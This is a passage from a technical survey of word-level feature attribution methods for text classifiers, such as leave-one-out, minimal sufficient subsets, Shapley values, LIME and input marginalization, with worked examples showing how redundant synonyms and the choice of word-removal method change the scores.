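In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) make a similar case for LOCO ("leave out covariates"), which measures how much worse a regression predicts without a given variable. If the variable is perfectly correlated with another, LOCO is 0. They call this technically correct, since predictions get no worse without the variable, but warn that users could easily conclude the regression doesn't depend on it. They still recommend a slightly modified LOCO, partly because it is simple and has a clear meaning.

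LOCO measures a variable's importance across a whole population, and it gives zeros for a different reason. It compares the best prediction from all the variables with the best prediction without the variable in question, so the remaining variables can make up for the missing one. If "hidden" and "gem" always occur together, LOCO gives both words 0, even though deleting either from a review would lower the logit of a linear classifier with a weight of 0.6 for each.

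*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) shows that a trained network can rely heavily on an embedding dimension that a retrained network can mostly do without. In networks trained on GloVe word embeddings, setting one dimension to zero did far more damage than erasing any other on almost all of eight word-level tasks. When networks were retrained without it, another dimension became dominant, and performance hardly changed on seven of the tasks. On the eighth, word sentiment, accuracy fell from 0.857 to 0.818.

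### The smallest set that changes the prediction

If single deletions miss redundant words, one remedy is to delete sets of words. Li and colleagues look for the smallest set D whose removal changes the predicted label:

minimise |D| such that label(text without D) ≠ label(text).

In the two-word example the solution is {"great", "wonderful"}, so both words get recognition. The difficulty is the size of the search. A review of 120 words, the average in their hotel data, has 7,140 pairs of words, 280,840 triples and about 190 million sets of five. They therefore train a second network, the policy, to propose sets:

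1. The policy reads the classifier's internal representation of each word and outputs a probability of removing that word.
2. A random draw from these probabilities decides which words go into D.
3. The classifier, whose weights stay fixed, labels the remaining text.
4. The policy earns a reward of 1/|D| if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't, minus a penalty γ for every switch between keeping and removing within a sentence.
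5. Training makes decisions that earned more than the expected reward more likely.

Training the policy takes many runs of the classifier, but the policy can then process a new review with little computation. It may not find the smallest set of words, and the penalty, which produces readable phrases, can even make a larger set score higher. For example, if γ is 0.1, removing two separate words from the middle of a sentence involves four switches and earns ½ − 0.4 = 0.10, while removing three adjacent words involves two switches and earns ⅓ − 0.2 = 0.13.

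The results on hotel reviews are examples rather than measurements. The policy mostly removed phrases about the aspect in question, such as service or location. It had to remove more words to change the predictions of a bi-directional LSTM than those of a memory network, which uses attention over words and sentences. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the memory network was better. It could also mean that the LSTM used more phrases as evidence for the same rating, or that the policy was worse at finding which words to remove for the LSTM.

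Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later defined the task more strictly in *CIDR*. Removing the set of words must bring the probability of the predicted class down to a threshold, and removing only part of the set must not. They cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A greedy algorithm exists for networks with no negative weights, but ordinary text classifiers don't meet this condition.

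CIDR scores each pair of words by adding the two words' integrated gradients to a fraction β of what each word scores when the other is absent. When β = ½ and the two words have a joint effect of 1, the pair scores 2 if either word is enough on its own, 1.5 if their effects add up, and 1 if they work only together. CIDR then solves a knapsack problem to keep as many pairs as possible in the text without their total score exceeding a limit. Because the limit is an estimate, CIDR solves ten randomly varied versions of the problem and retains the pairs that recur often enough.

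With the transformer BERT and a threshold of 0.5, CIDR's sets met both requirements for 59% of SST-2 sentences and 57% of IMDB reviews. The best competing method reached 40% and 38%. The competing methods rank single words, and their rankings were cut off at a fixed length. None was designed for this task, so CIDR's lead is unsurprising.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, search for sets that preserve a decision instead of sets that change it. They object that a set found by removal depends on the text left behind. In "great film, slow start", for example, deleting "great" may change the prediction partly because "slow" is still there. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of words that keeps the output at or above a threshold τ when a mask replaces every other word. Their algorithm finds several subsets that share no words:

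1. Start with the whole text. Try masking each remaining word, and mask for good the one whose loss leaves the output highest. Repeat until every word is masked, and record the order.
2. Restore the words in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches τ. The restored words form one subset.
3. Mask that subset in the original text and repeat both steps on the other words, until the output for the words that remain is below τ.

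With τ = 0.5, the first round on "great film, wonderful cast" masks "film" and "cast" early because removing them doesn't lower the classifier's confidence. "Great" and "wonderful" then tie. If the algorithm masks "great" first, "wonderful" remains as the first subset. The second round gives "great" as the second subset, and the remaining words no longer reach the threshold. The search returns each word as a sufficient reason for the prediction, whereas leave-one-out scored both 0.

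One sweep over a 120-word review takes 120 + 119 + … + 1 = 7,260 runs of the classifier, compared with 121 for leave-one-out, and each further subset needs another sweep. Many of the runs can happen in parallel. No single word can be dropped from a resulting subset without the output falling below τ, but a smaller subset that reaches τ may exist because the search doesn't test most combinations.

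Carter and colleagues applied the algorithm to an LSTM that predicts aroma ratings from beer reviews, on a scale from 0 to 1, with τ = 0.85 for positive predictions. Most reviews yielded one or two disjoint subsets, and the paper shows one review that yielded three. If a review has a second subset, masking every word of the first leaves the decision unchanged, so the whole first subset is redundant for that decision. The median subset contained 3.9% of a review's words. When the researchers added words in order of their leave-one-out scores until the output reached the threshold, they needed 5.1%, and with integrated gradients they needed 7.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to integrated gradients because the researchers discarded the signs of its scores.

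They also trained a convolutional network on the same reviews and grouped the subsets from both networks. In one group, 79% of the subsets came from the convolutional network, and the most frequent were the single words "great" (248 times), "amazing" (119), "wonderful" (112) and "fantastic" (75). When one such word is enough for a prediction, deleting either of two from a review would usually leave the prediction above the threshold. The LSTM's subsets included combinations such as "wonderful amazing" and even "amazing amazing", where one word of praise was not enough. Redundancy between the same words can therefore differ considerably even between classifiers that, like these two, are about equally accurate.

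### When several sets are equally small

In the two-word example, {"great"} and {"wonderful"} are both smallest sufficient sets. A search that returns only one of them brings back the original problem, because the other word gets no credit. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that many methods that search for such sets are designed to return only one.

Returning disjoint sets only partly solves this. The same work gives an example in which {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"} are both sufficient. After finding the first set, Carter and colleagues' algorithm would miss the second because "Tastes" is already used, so "refreshing" would be left out. But listing every minimal set quickly becomes impractical. If a review contains ten words of praise and any five are enough, there are 252 minimal sufficient sets, while a disjoint collection contains only two.

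The problem persists in current work on whole corpora. *Optimization Techniques for Solving the Minimum Red--Blue Separating Set Problem* (2026) looks for the fewest words that separate human-written texts from ChatGPT's. Stop words such as "the" and "of" made up only about 6% of the vocabulary, but in 28 of 32 test cases they were enough to separate the texts, typically with a set as small as one drawn from the full vocabulary. Separation was still possible without stop words, but the median set was 1.84 times as large. The paper concludes that belonging to one minimum set is not enough to measure a word's importance.

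Minimal sufficient subsets convey information that a single score per word cannot. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) argues that these subsets and Shapley values aim at different kinds of correct explanation, even for trivial models. The list {"great"}, {"wonderful"} shows that either word is enough, whereas integrated gradients gives each word ½, as it would for a classifier that needs both words or one that adds ½ for each.

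## Averaging over subsets of words with Shapley values and LIME

Leave-one-out tests each word only with all the other words present. Shapley values and LIME test it with many different subsets of the other words removed and average the results. This gives both words in the two-word example a non-zero score, but it also makes each word's score depend on how many other words carry the same information.

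### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 to divide the earnings of a group of cooperating players. In a text, the players are the words and their earnings are v(N). All the words start masked and are unmasked one at a time in some order. Each word gets credit for the change in output when it is unmasked. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all n! orders of the n words.

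The change depends on which words are already visible but not on the order in which they appeared, so one can group the orders by subset:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain word i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before it. The two-word example has only two orders. "Great" raises the output from 0 to 1 if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is

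½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = ½,

and the same holds for "wonderful".

Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms, which Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, state as follows:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N). This is the same property as completeness.
- Symmetry: two words get the same score if they change the output by the same amount whichever other words are present.
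- Nullity: a word that never changes the output, whichever other words are present, gets 0.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Leave-one-out satisfies all of these except efficiency. Methods that drop symmetry instead can give very uneven scores. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives the example of the function x₁x₂x₃ with all three inputs equal to 1. Always adding the inputs in the same order gives the last one full credit and the other two none, whereas Shapley values give each ⅓. With redundant words, a fixed order would give all the credit to the first word added.

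In *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, an example in the documentation of the software library shapiq, a transformer trained on IMDB reviews scores the sentence "I really loved this amazing film" 0.472 higher than a fully masked one. "Amazing" gets 0.156 of this, "loved" 0.147 and "really" 0.137, while the other three words share the remaining 0.03. The three leading words could get these scores whether they each add their own amount or overlap and share the credit.

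### Where integrated gradients agree

Integrated gradients also give each input ½ if the classifier computes min(1, x₁ + x₂), because the gradient for each input is 1 on the first half of the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and 0 on the second half.

This agreement depends on what the function does between the baseline and the input. Shapley values use only the outputs for whole words present or absent, while integrated gradients use every point on the line. Suppose the classifier computes max(x₁, 0.9x₂), so that "great" alone gives 1 and "wonderful" alone gives 0.9. The two inputs are equal along the line, so x₁ is larger than 0.9x₂ and the gradient for "wonderful" is always 0. Integrated gradients therefore give "great" 1 and "wonderful" 0. The Shapley values are ½ · (1 + 0.1) = 0.55 and ½ · (0.9 + 0) = 0.45. In a network with max pooling, integrated gradients can assign zero relevance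 to a redundant word that has a nonzero Shapley value.

### How synonyms dilute each other's scores

Suppose a review contains "great", "wonderful", "lovely" and "funny". The classifier's output rises by 0.9 if at least one of the first three words is present, and by a further 0.4 if "funny" is. Shapley values are linear, so we can divide the two amounts separately. "Funny" gets the whole 0.4. Of the three synonyms, only the first one added changes the output, and each is added first in a third of the orders, so each gets 0.9 / 3 = 0.3.

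| Word | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| "wonderful" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| "lovely" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| "funny" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

All three synonyms rank below "funny", although deleting them together would lower the output by 0.9 and deleting "funny" would lower it by only 0.4. With two synonyms, each would get 0.45 and rank above "funny". With five, each would get 0.18. The more often a reviewer repeats a judgement in different words, the less important each of those words appears. The synonyms' scores still add up to 0.9, but a reader has to know which scores to add, and someone who looks only at the top-ranked word would miss the main reason for the prediction.

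People who use Shapley values to select variables have the opposite complaint. Balestra, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Features Ranking via Coalitional Game Theory for Categorical Data*, object that correlated variables get similar scores and can fill the top of a ranking. With two synonyms at 0.45 and "funny" at 0.4, the synonyms would take the top two places, and the second would add nothing to the first. Their method ranks variables one at a time and lowers each candidate's score by its overlap with the variables already ranked. This helps in choosing a small set of variables, but it would push "wonderful" down the list just because "great" came first.

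A third approach is meant to undo the dilution. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) gives a feature's contribution less weight when a similar feature is already present, and ignores the contribution if the two are nearly identical. In the two-word example, averaging only over the order in which a word is added first would give each word a score of 1. These scores avoid dilution but add up to 2, twice the output.

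### LIME for text

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates a classifier around one text with a linear function. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default procedure for a text with d distinct words:

1. Draw a number s between 1 and d at random, then choose s distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of each.
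2. Run the classifier on the shortened text and record the probability of the class.
3. Repeat this until there are 5,000 shortened texts.
4. Give each shortened text the weight exp(−D² / 2ν²), where D = 1 − √(1 − s/d) measures its distance from the original and the bandwidth ν is 0.25.
5. Fit a linear function b + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d to the recorded probabilities by weighted ridge regression, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if not. The slopes βᵢ are the relevance scores.

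A text missing a tenth of its distinct words gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02.

LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so a review that contains "good" ten times has a single score for "good". Repeating a word therefore doesn't dilute its score, whereas it would if each occurrence were a separate player in a Shapley calculation. The drawback is that LIME combines the effects of a word like "not" in one number, even if it supports the prediction in one clause and counts against it in another.

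Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, with enough samples, the slopes settle at fixed values, for which they give formulas. For a linear classifier on TF-IDF values, and a large bandwidth, the score of a word is about 1.36 times its weight times its TF-IDF value. They also cover a classifier that outputs 1 only if all of p particular words are present. In a long text and with a large bandwidth, their formula gives each of those words a score of about

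6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2)),

which is 1 for one word, 0.5 for two and 0.3 for three. All other words get about 0.

LIME's scores are linear in the classifier's output, so these values can also be used to score words that can replace each other. "Great or wonderful" equals z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂, which gives each word 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as its Shapley value. For the three synonyms worth 0.9, each word gets 0.9 · (1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.27, slightly less than its Shapley value of 0.3.

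In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) tested LIME on a classifier that predicts "positive" if a review contains "good" or contains both "not" and "bad". When all three words are present, leave-one-out scores each of them 0, because no single deletion changes the prediction. The formula for LIME scores gives about 0.7 for "good" and 0.2 each for "not" and "bad", close to the Shapley values of 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. In their experiment, LIME also gave "not" and "bad" equal positive scores and "good" a higher one. Anchors, which looks for a short set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction, returned only "good".

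### Why correlated words don't destabilise LIME's regression

LIME fits a regression to shortened versions of one text, which it makes by deleting words at random. Even if "hidden" and "gem" never occur apart in the corpus, many of the shortened texts contain one without the other. LIME therefore avoids the collinearity that arises in a regression on the corpus, where the data cannot separate the effects of words that always occur together.

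The probability that a given set of words survives the deletions depends on the number of words in the set, and not on which words they are. In a long text, one word survives in about ½ of the samples and two given words both survive in about ⅓. The correlation between the presence of any two words is therefore

(⅓ − ¼) / ¼ = ⅓,

before weighting, whether they are synonyms or have nothing to do with each other. This mild correlation arises because some samples lose many words and others lose few.

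In LIME, redundancy shows up as lack of fit. If the four versions of the two-word example have equal weight, the best linear function is 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂:

| Words present | Classifier's output | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| "great" only | 1 | 0.75 |
| "wonderful" only | 1 | 0.75 |
| both | 1 | 1.25 |

The regression easily finds the two slopes, but no linear function can rise by 1 when either word is added first and then stay level when the other is added. If the classifier needs both words, the slopes are again ½ and ½, but the fitted value for the full text is 0.75 instead of 1.25. The slopes are therefore the same whether the words replace or require each other, but comparing the fitted value with the true output can indicate which is the case.

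When LIME's scores are unstable, the cause is more likely to be the bandwidth or the number of samples. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. The number of samples their theorem requires for a given accuracy grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the number of distinct words multiplies the required samples by 512. This bound is probably far too high, since 5,000 samples were enough to closely match their formulas on reviews of about 30 distinct words.

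A different choice of weights turns the same kind of regression into a way of computing Shapley values. This method is known as KernelSHAP. In the notation of *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), which uses it to score 100 adjectives, a version of the input with |z| of its M features present has the weight

(M − 1) / (C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|)),

where C(M, |z|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full input, so the fit must be exact there. In the two-word example, this forces the intercept to be 0 and the slopes to add up to 1. The best slopes are ½ and ½, and the fitted value for either word alone is ½ instead of 1. Both regressions misrepresent the redundancy, but KernelSHAP places all of the error on the partial texts.

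### Do Shapley values solve the problem of correlation?

Verdinelli and Wasserman quote Williamson and Feng, who wrote in 2020 that Shapley values "clearly address the issue of correlated features" because two interchangeable variables get the same positive value instead of zero. The claim is about importance across a population, where the alternative is LOCO, the loss of accuracy when a model must do without a variable.

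If a set of variables is valued by how accurately it predicts the outcome, a variable's Shapley value is a weighted average of its LOCO scores over all smaller models. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) criticizes LOCO for using only the full model, because two variables can then have the same score even if one is much more useful in small models. A variable that improves any of the smaller models gets a positive Shapley value, so redundant variables no longer score zero.

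Verdinelli and Wasserman reply with two simple cases. In the first, the outcome depends only on X₁, with coefficient β, and the other d − 1 variables are exact copies of it. The LOCO score of X₁ is 0 and its Shapley value is β²/d. With β = 1 and 20 variables, that Shapley value is 0.05, compared with 1 if the variables were independent. In the second case, the outcome depends on the copies and not on X₁, yet X₁ gets a share of the credit. They conclude that distributing the signal among correlated variables, as Shapley values do, doesn't solve the problem.

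*Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a method that computes LOCO within random subsets of variables. The method can select a useful variable even if it has a perfect copy, but a useless variable that is correlated with a useful one also looks somewhat useful.

Of Verdinelli and Wasserman's cases, only the first, dilution, necessarily carries over to the words of a single text. The three synonyms are an example. Whether an unused word gets credit depends on how words are removed. If masks replace the removed words, a word with no effect on the classifier gets 0 by nullity, so "gem" scores 0 in the classifier that puts all its weight on "hidden". With conditional removal, "gem" can get credit because its presence makes "hidden" a likely replacement when "hidden" is removed.

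The converse of nullity is also false, because a word with a Shapley value of 0 may still affect the output. Suppose the output is −0.5 for "not" alone, −1 for "bad" alone, and −0.5 for "not bad". "Not" lowers the output by 0.5 when added first and raises it by 0.5 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0. But deleting it from the full text would lower the output from −0.5 to −1. This cancellation requires a word whose effect changes sign, so it cannot happen among words of praise that only raise the output.

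*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs classifiers in which a relevant feature gets a Shapley value of 0 and an irrelevant one gets a non-zero value. A feature counts as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the defence that Shapley values and relevance are just different measures, because supporters have justified Shapley values with much stronger claims, including that features with no influence on a prediction get 0. But a feature outside every minimal sufficient set can still change the output for some subsets, and the nullity axiom requires a score of 0 only for features that never do. The constructions therefore refute the use of Shapley values as a test of relevance but leave the axioms intact.

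### Equal shares and the duplicate-feature objection

The argument for giving "great" and "wonderful" equal scores is that they are interchangeable in the value function. Symmetry applies to that function, not to the model's formula. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) gives the example of X₁ + X₂ with both inputs equal to 2. If 2 is common for one input and rare for the other, averaging over typical replacements gives the rare one more credit, even though the two are interchangeable in the formula. The paper describes this as reasonable because the unusual input moves the output further from its average.

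Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that equal shares depend on an arbitrary decision about what to count as a separate feature. They take a model with two features, A and B, and add a third, C, that is always identical to B. The predictions stay the same, but the scores of both A and B can change. As an example with text, suppose "moving" alone is worth 0.6, "great" alone 0.8 and the two together 1.0, and that "wonderful" is fully interchangeable with "great".

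| Word | Score without "wonderful" | Score with "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|
| "moving" | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| "great" | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| "wonderful" | – | 0.33 |

The output is 1.0 with or without "wonderful". Adding "wonderful" lowers the scores of both "great" and "moving", but raises the total for the judgement that "great" and "wonderful" share from 0.60 to 0.67. "Moving" loses credit because it comes before both of those words in only a third of the orders, whereas it came before "great" alone in half.

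The reviewer, not the analyst, chose to write "wonderful", so the word is a real part of the text. This only partly answers the objection, because the analyst still chooses whether the players are word fragments, words or phrases. Scoring "great and wonderful" as one phrase would restore the original 0.40 and 0.60. Owen values, which divide credit among groups and then within them, make this choice explicit.

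Frye and colleagues respond by giving up symmetry. Their asymmetric Shapley values average over orders with unequal weights, so that a feature known to cause another can always come first and receive the credit for what they share. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this solves the duplicate problem when the causes are known, but consider the method's sensitivity to such prior knowledge a significant limitation. Neither of two synonyms in a review clearly causes the other. Reading order could determine which comes first, but "great" would then get 1 and "wonderful" 0 only because "great" appears earlier.

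Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people want additive shares. In an example they cite, beetles with either of two mutations grow longer wings at a certain temperature. People prefer to explain the long wings by the temperature, which is necessary, rather than by a mutation that the other could replace. Shapley values give the temperature ⅔, but they still give each mutation ⅙. Whether this is a fault depends on the question. A developer who wants to know which words the classifier responds to should see the replaceable ones too.

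Verdinelli and Wasserman raise two further objections. They argue that most subsets of variables make poor models, so it is unclear why they should affect a variable's importance, and that a Shapley value of, say, 7.2 has no clear interpretation. The first objection is partly right for text, where many subsets are fragments that no one would write. But only subsets without "wonderful" can show that the classifier responds to "great". A Shapley value does have an exact meaning, the average change over random orders, but users are more likely to want to know what leave-one-out measures.

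### The cost of long reviews

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) notes that calculating Shapley values exactly takes at least 2ᵈ operations for d features. For a 120-word review, that is about 10³⁶ runs of the classifier, so in practice one has to estimate the values.

The simplest estimate averages each word's credit over a random sample of orders. For a 120-word review, each order takes 121 runs and gives one credit value for every word. If the classifier adds up the words' effects, one order is enough, because a word's credit is the same in every order. Redundant words require more orders because their credit varies from one order to another. In the two-word example, "great" gets 1 in half of the orders and 0 in the other half, so its average over 100 random orders still has a standard error of 0.05. If those two words were part of a 120-word review, the 100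 orders would take 12,100 runs.

KernelSHAP fits its regression to a sample of subsets instead, but it can also be inaccurate for texts. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) introduces a nearly exact method for models with a particular product structure, which can be used to measure the error of other estimators. The researchers ran KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples per text on classifiers for four text collections. They left out IMDB because its long reviews would have required far more samples each. In the median text, the largest error was 10% to 43% of the largest score, depending on the collection. Errors of this size could reverse the order of a synonym at 0.3 and "funny" at 0.4.

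Newer estimators replace the linear function with one that can represent redundancy. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes PolySHAP, which fits a polynomial. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which includes a product term, matches the two-word example exactly. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) fit models such as decision trees, whose own Shapley values are quick to compute, and use random sampling to correct for the difference between the fitted model and the classifier. They report errors up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and up to 11 times lower than those from sampling orders. *ShapleyOG* (2026) estimates the scores adaptively with Gaussian processes, which predict a function's values from a sample of them.

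Better estimates reduce the noise in the scores but not the dilution. They also cannot distinguish words that can replace each other from words that require each other, because Shapley values depend only on the differences between v(S) and the value of all the words outside S. For two words, these differences are v(both) − v(neither) and v(first) − v(second). They equal 1 and 0 whether either word is enough or the classifier needs both.

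## What it means for a word to be absent

Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values all require the classifier's output for a text with some words missing. A neural network cannot process a gap, so each missing word must be either replaced with something else or deleted. This choice especially affects the scores of similar or correlated words, because the remaining words often reveal what the missing word was.

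### Four ways to remove a word

Suppose "great" has to go from the review "The movie is great. I really liked it". The common options are:

| Method | What the classifier receives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The movie is. I really liked it" | The sentence is ungrammatical and all later words move up one place |
| Mask token | A special token in place of "great" | Most sentiment classifiers never met this token in their sentiment training |
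| Zero embedding | A vector of zeros in place of the embedding of "great" | No real word has this embedding |
| Resampling | Many versions of the text, with "good", "long", "terrible" and so on | The scores also depend on the language model that supplies the words |

The first three are forms of interventional removal, which does not depend on the remaining context. Resampling is conditional removal, because the remaining words determine which replacements are likely.

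Interventional removal often produces texts unlike any in the training data, and the output may then change because the text is strange. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which their classifier rates as positive with probability 0.979. When they replaced the second comma with a padding token, which normally fills short texts up to a standard length, the probability fell to 0.890. The comma appears to matter, although it conveys nothing about the film. Kim and colleagues call this padding token "zero" because it is number 0 in the vocabulary, so their zero baseline is not necessarily an embedding of zeros. They left the mask token out of their comparison, arguing that only BERT's pretraining uses it and that texts containing it would therefore be just as unlike a sentiment classifier's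 training data.

### Input marginalization

Kim and colleagues' alternative, input marginalization, replaces the word with every plausible candidate and averages the results. The output without word i is

p(y | x without i) = Σ p(w | x without i) · p(y | x with w in place of i),

where y is the class and the sum runs over the candidates w. To score one word, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Put BERT's mask token in place of word i, and let BERT estimate how likely each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary is in that position.
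2. Discard candidates with a probability of 10⁻⁵ or less.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text and run the sentiment classifier.
4. Average the outputs, weighted by the candidates' probabilities.
5. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original output, where the log-odds of p are log₂(p / (1 − p)).

In the comma example, the candidate "not" would lower the output to 0.457. But BERT gives it a probability of only 0.002, so it lowers the average by about 0.001.

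The resulting score compares a word with others the writer could have used instead. In "a bit disappointing", the word "bit" counts against the negative class because likely alternatives such as "very" would have made the sentence more negative. Kim and colleagues found this effect with input marginalization, but not when they replaced the word with a padding token.

The cutoff in step 2 leaves 791 candidates per word on average, and the resulting scores have a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary. Even so, a 120-word review would take about 95,000 runs of the classifier. Kim and colleagues also extend the formula to two words at once, by filling one gap and then the other. This could reveal two synonyms that each seem irrelevant only because the other is still in the text, but at 791 candidates per gap, a single pair would take about 626,000 runs.

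Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, presents a closely related method called OLM, which he first published with Christoph Alt in 2020. "Occlusion" is another word for removal. The relevance of a word is the average difference in output between the original text and the resampled ones:

r(i) = f(x) − Σ p(w | x without i) · f(x with w in place of i).

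Harbecke compared OLM with other methods on three tasks, including SST-2, to show that its scores differ from theirs. This difference does not make OLM's scores more accurate, and he argues that explanations are difficult to evaluate.

In both methods, a word's score depends on the language model as well as the classifier. With standard BERT, "film" scored 0.256 and "movie" scored 0.631 on one set of SST-2 examples, though these words should hardly matter in a film review. After Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on SST-2 text, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321, although the sentiment classifier was the same.

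### How resampling under-credits predictable words

In "The movie is great. I really liked it", the second sentence tells the language model that the missing word is probably positive. Suppose the classifier's output for the full review is 0.98. If 90% of the replacements are positive and keep the output at 0.98, while 10% are negative and lower it to 0.50, the average is

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.932.

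"Great" therefore gets a score of only 0.048. Without the second sentence, the language model has less context for choosing replacements. If its replacements split evenly between outputs of 0.98 and 0.10, the average is 0.54 and "great" scores 0.44, about nine times as much. On the log-odds scale the two scores are 1.8 and 5.4, so the gap narrows to a factor of three.

The score is lower for two reasons. First, the classifier still outputs 0.50 when "great" becomes "terrible", because "I really liked it" remains. If this were the only reason, outputs split evenly between 0.98 and 0.50 would average 0.74, giving a score of 0.24. Second, the language model assigns higher probability to positive words, which lowers the score further, from 0.24 to 0.048. This further drop does not depend on how the classifier works.

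The language model can therefore hide the relevance of a word that isn't redundant. Take the linear classifier that puts a weight of 1.2 on "gem" and none on "hidden". If the language model completes "a hidden ___" with "gem" 95% of the time, and with words of zero weight otherwise, the average logit is 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14. "Gem" then scores 1.2 − 1.14 = 0.06 and "hidden" scores 0, so almost all of the logit is credited to neither word. Deleting "gem" would give it the correct score of 1.2.

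If a language model samples replacements for a word and gives the original word a probability of q, the text stays the same in a share q of the samples. The classifier's average output can then fall by no more than 1 − q, for any classifier. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, show this with a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979 and "stone" a probability of 0.976, so replacing either word can lower the output by at most about 0.02. Both words' scores stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer, which they did three times.

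One possible fix is to exclude the original word from the replacements. Pham and colleagues point out that the other candidates for such a position have almost no probability, so using them would bring back the unnatural texts that resampling was meant to avoid. Synonyms such as "good" and "wonderful" would also remain among the replacements for "great".

Resampling can still give a redundant word more credit than deletion does. If deleting "great" from the two-sentence review left the output at 0.97, the word's leave-one-out score would be 0.01, compared with 0.048 from resampling. The resampling score is higher because some of the replacements add criticism, while deletion only removes praise.

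### How conditional Shapley values credit unused words

Conditional removal can cause the opposite distortion in Shapley values by giving credit to an input that the model ignores. In one example, the model is f = x₁, and its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. Both inputs equal 1 in the case to be explained.

With conditional removal, v(S) is the expected output given the inputs in S, minus the expected output when no inputs are known. If only x₂ is known, the best estimate of x₁ is 0.8, so v({x₂}) = 0.8. With interventional removal, x₁ takes its typical values regardless of x₂. These average 0, so v({x₂}) = 0.

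| Inputs present | v, conditional | v, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.8 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives the conditional Shapley values

φ₁ = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0.8) = 0.6

φ₂ = ½ · (0.8 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.4,

while the interventional values are 1 and 0. The same replacements give conditional leave-one-out scores of 0.2 and 0. Leave-one-out thus gives x₁ too little credit because x₂ is always there to predict it, and Shapley values give x₂ credit because it sometimes comes first and predicts x₁.

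For a linear model β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with such inputs and correlation ρ, Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general formula

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂),

and the same for φ₂ with the subscripts swapped. If x₂ were −1 instead of 1, the scores in the example would be 1.4 and −0.4. The unused input would then count against the output, because it suggests a low value of x₁.

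*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) has a version with binary inputs, which is closer to the case of words. The input x₁ always equals a hidden cause Z, x₂ equals Z with probability p, and the model again outputs x₁. Z could be a reviewer's opinion of a film, and x₁ and x₂ the presence of two words of praise, only the first of which affects the classifier. If each word is equally likely to be present or absent, p is 0.9 and both words are present, the conditional Shapley values are 0.3 for the first word and 0.2 for the second. The interventional values are 0.5 and 0.

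### Estimating the missing inputs

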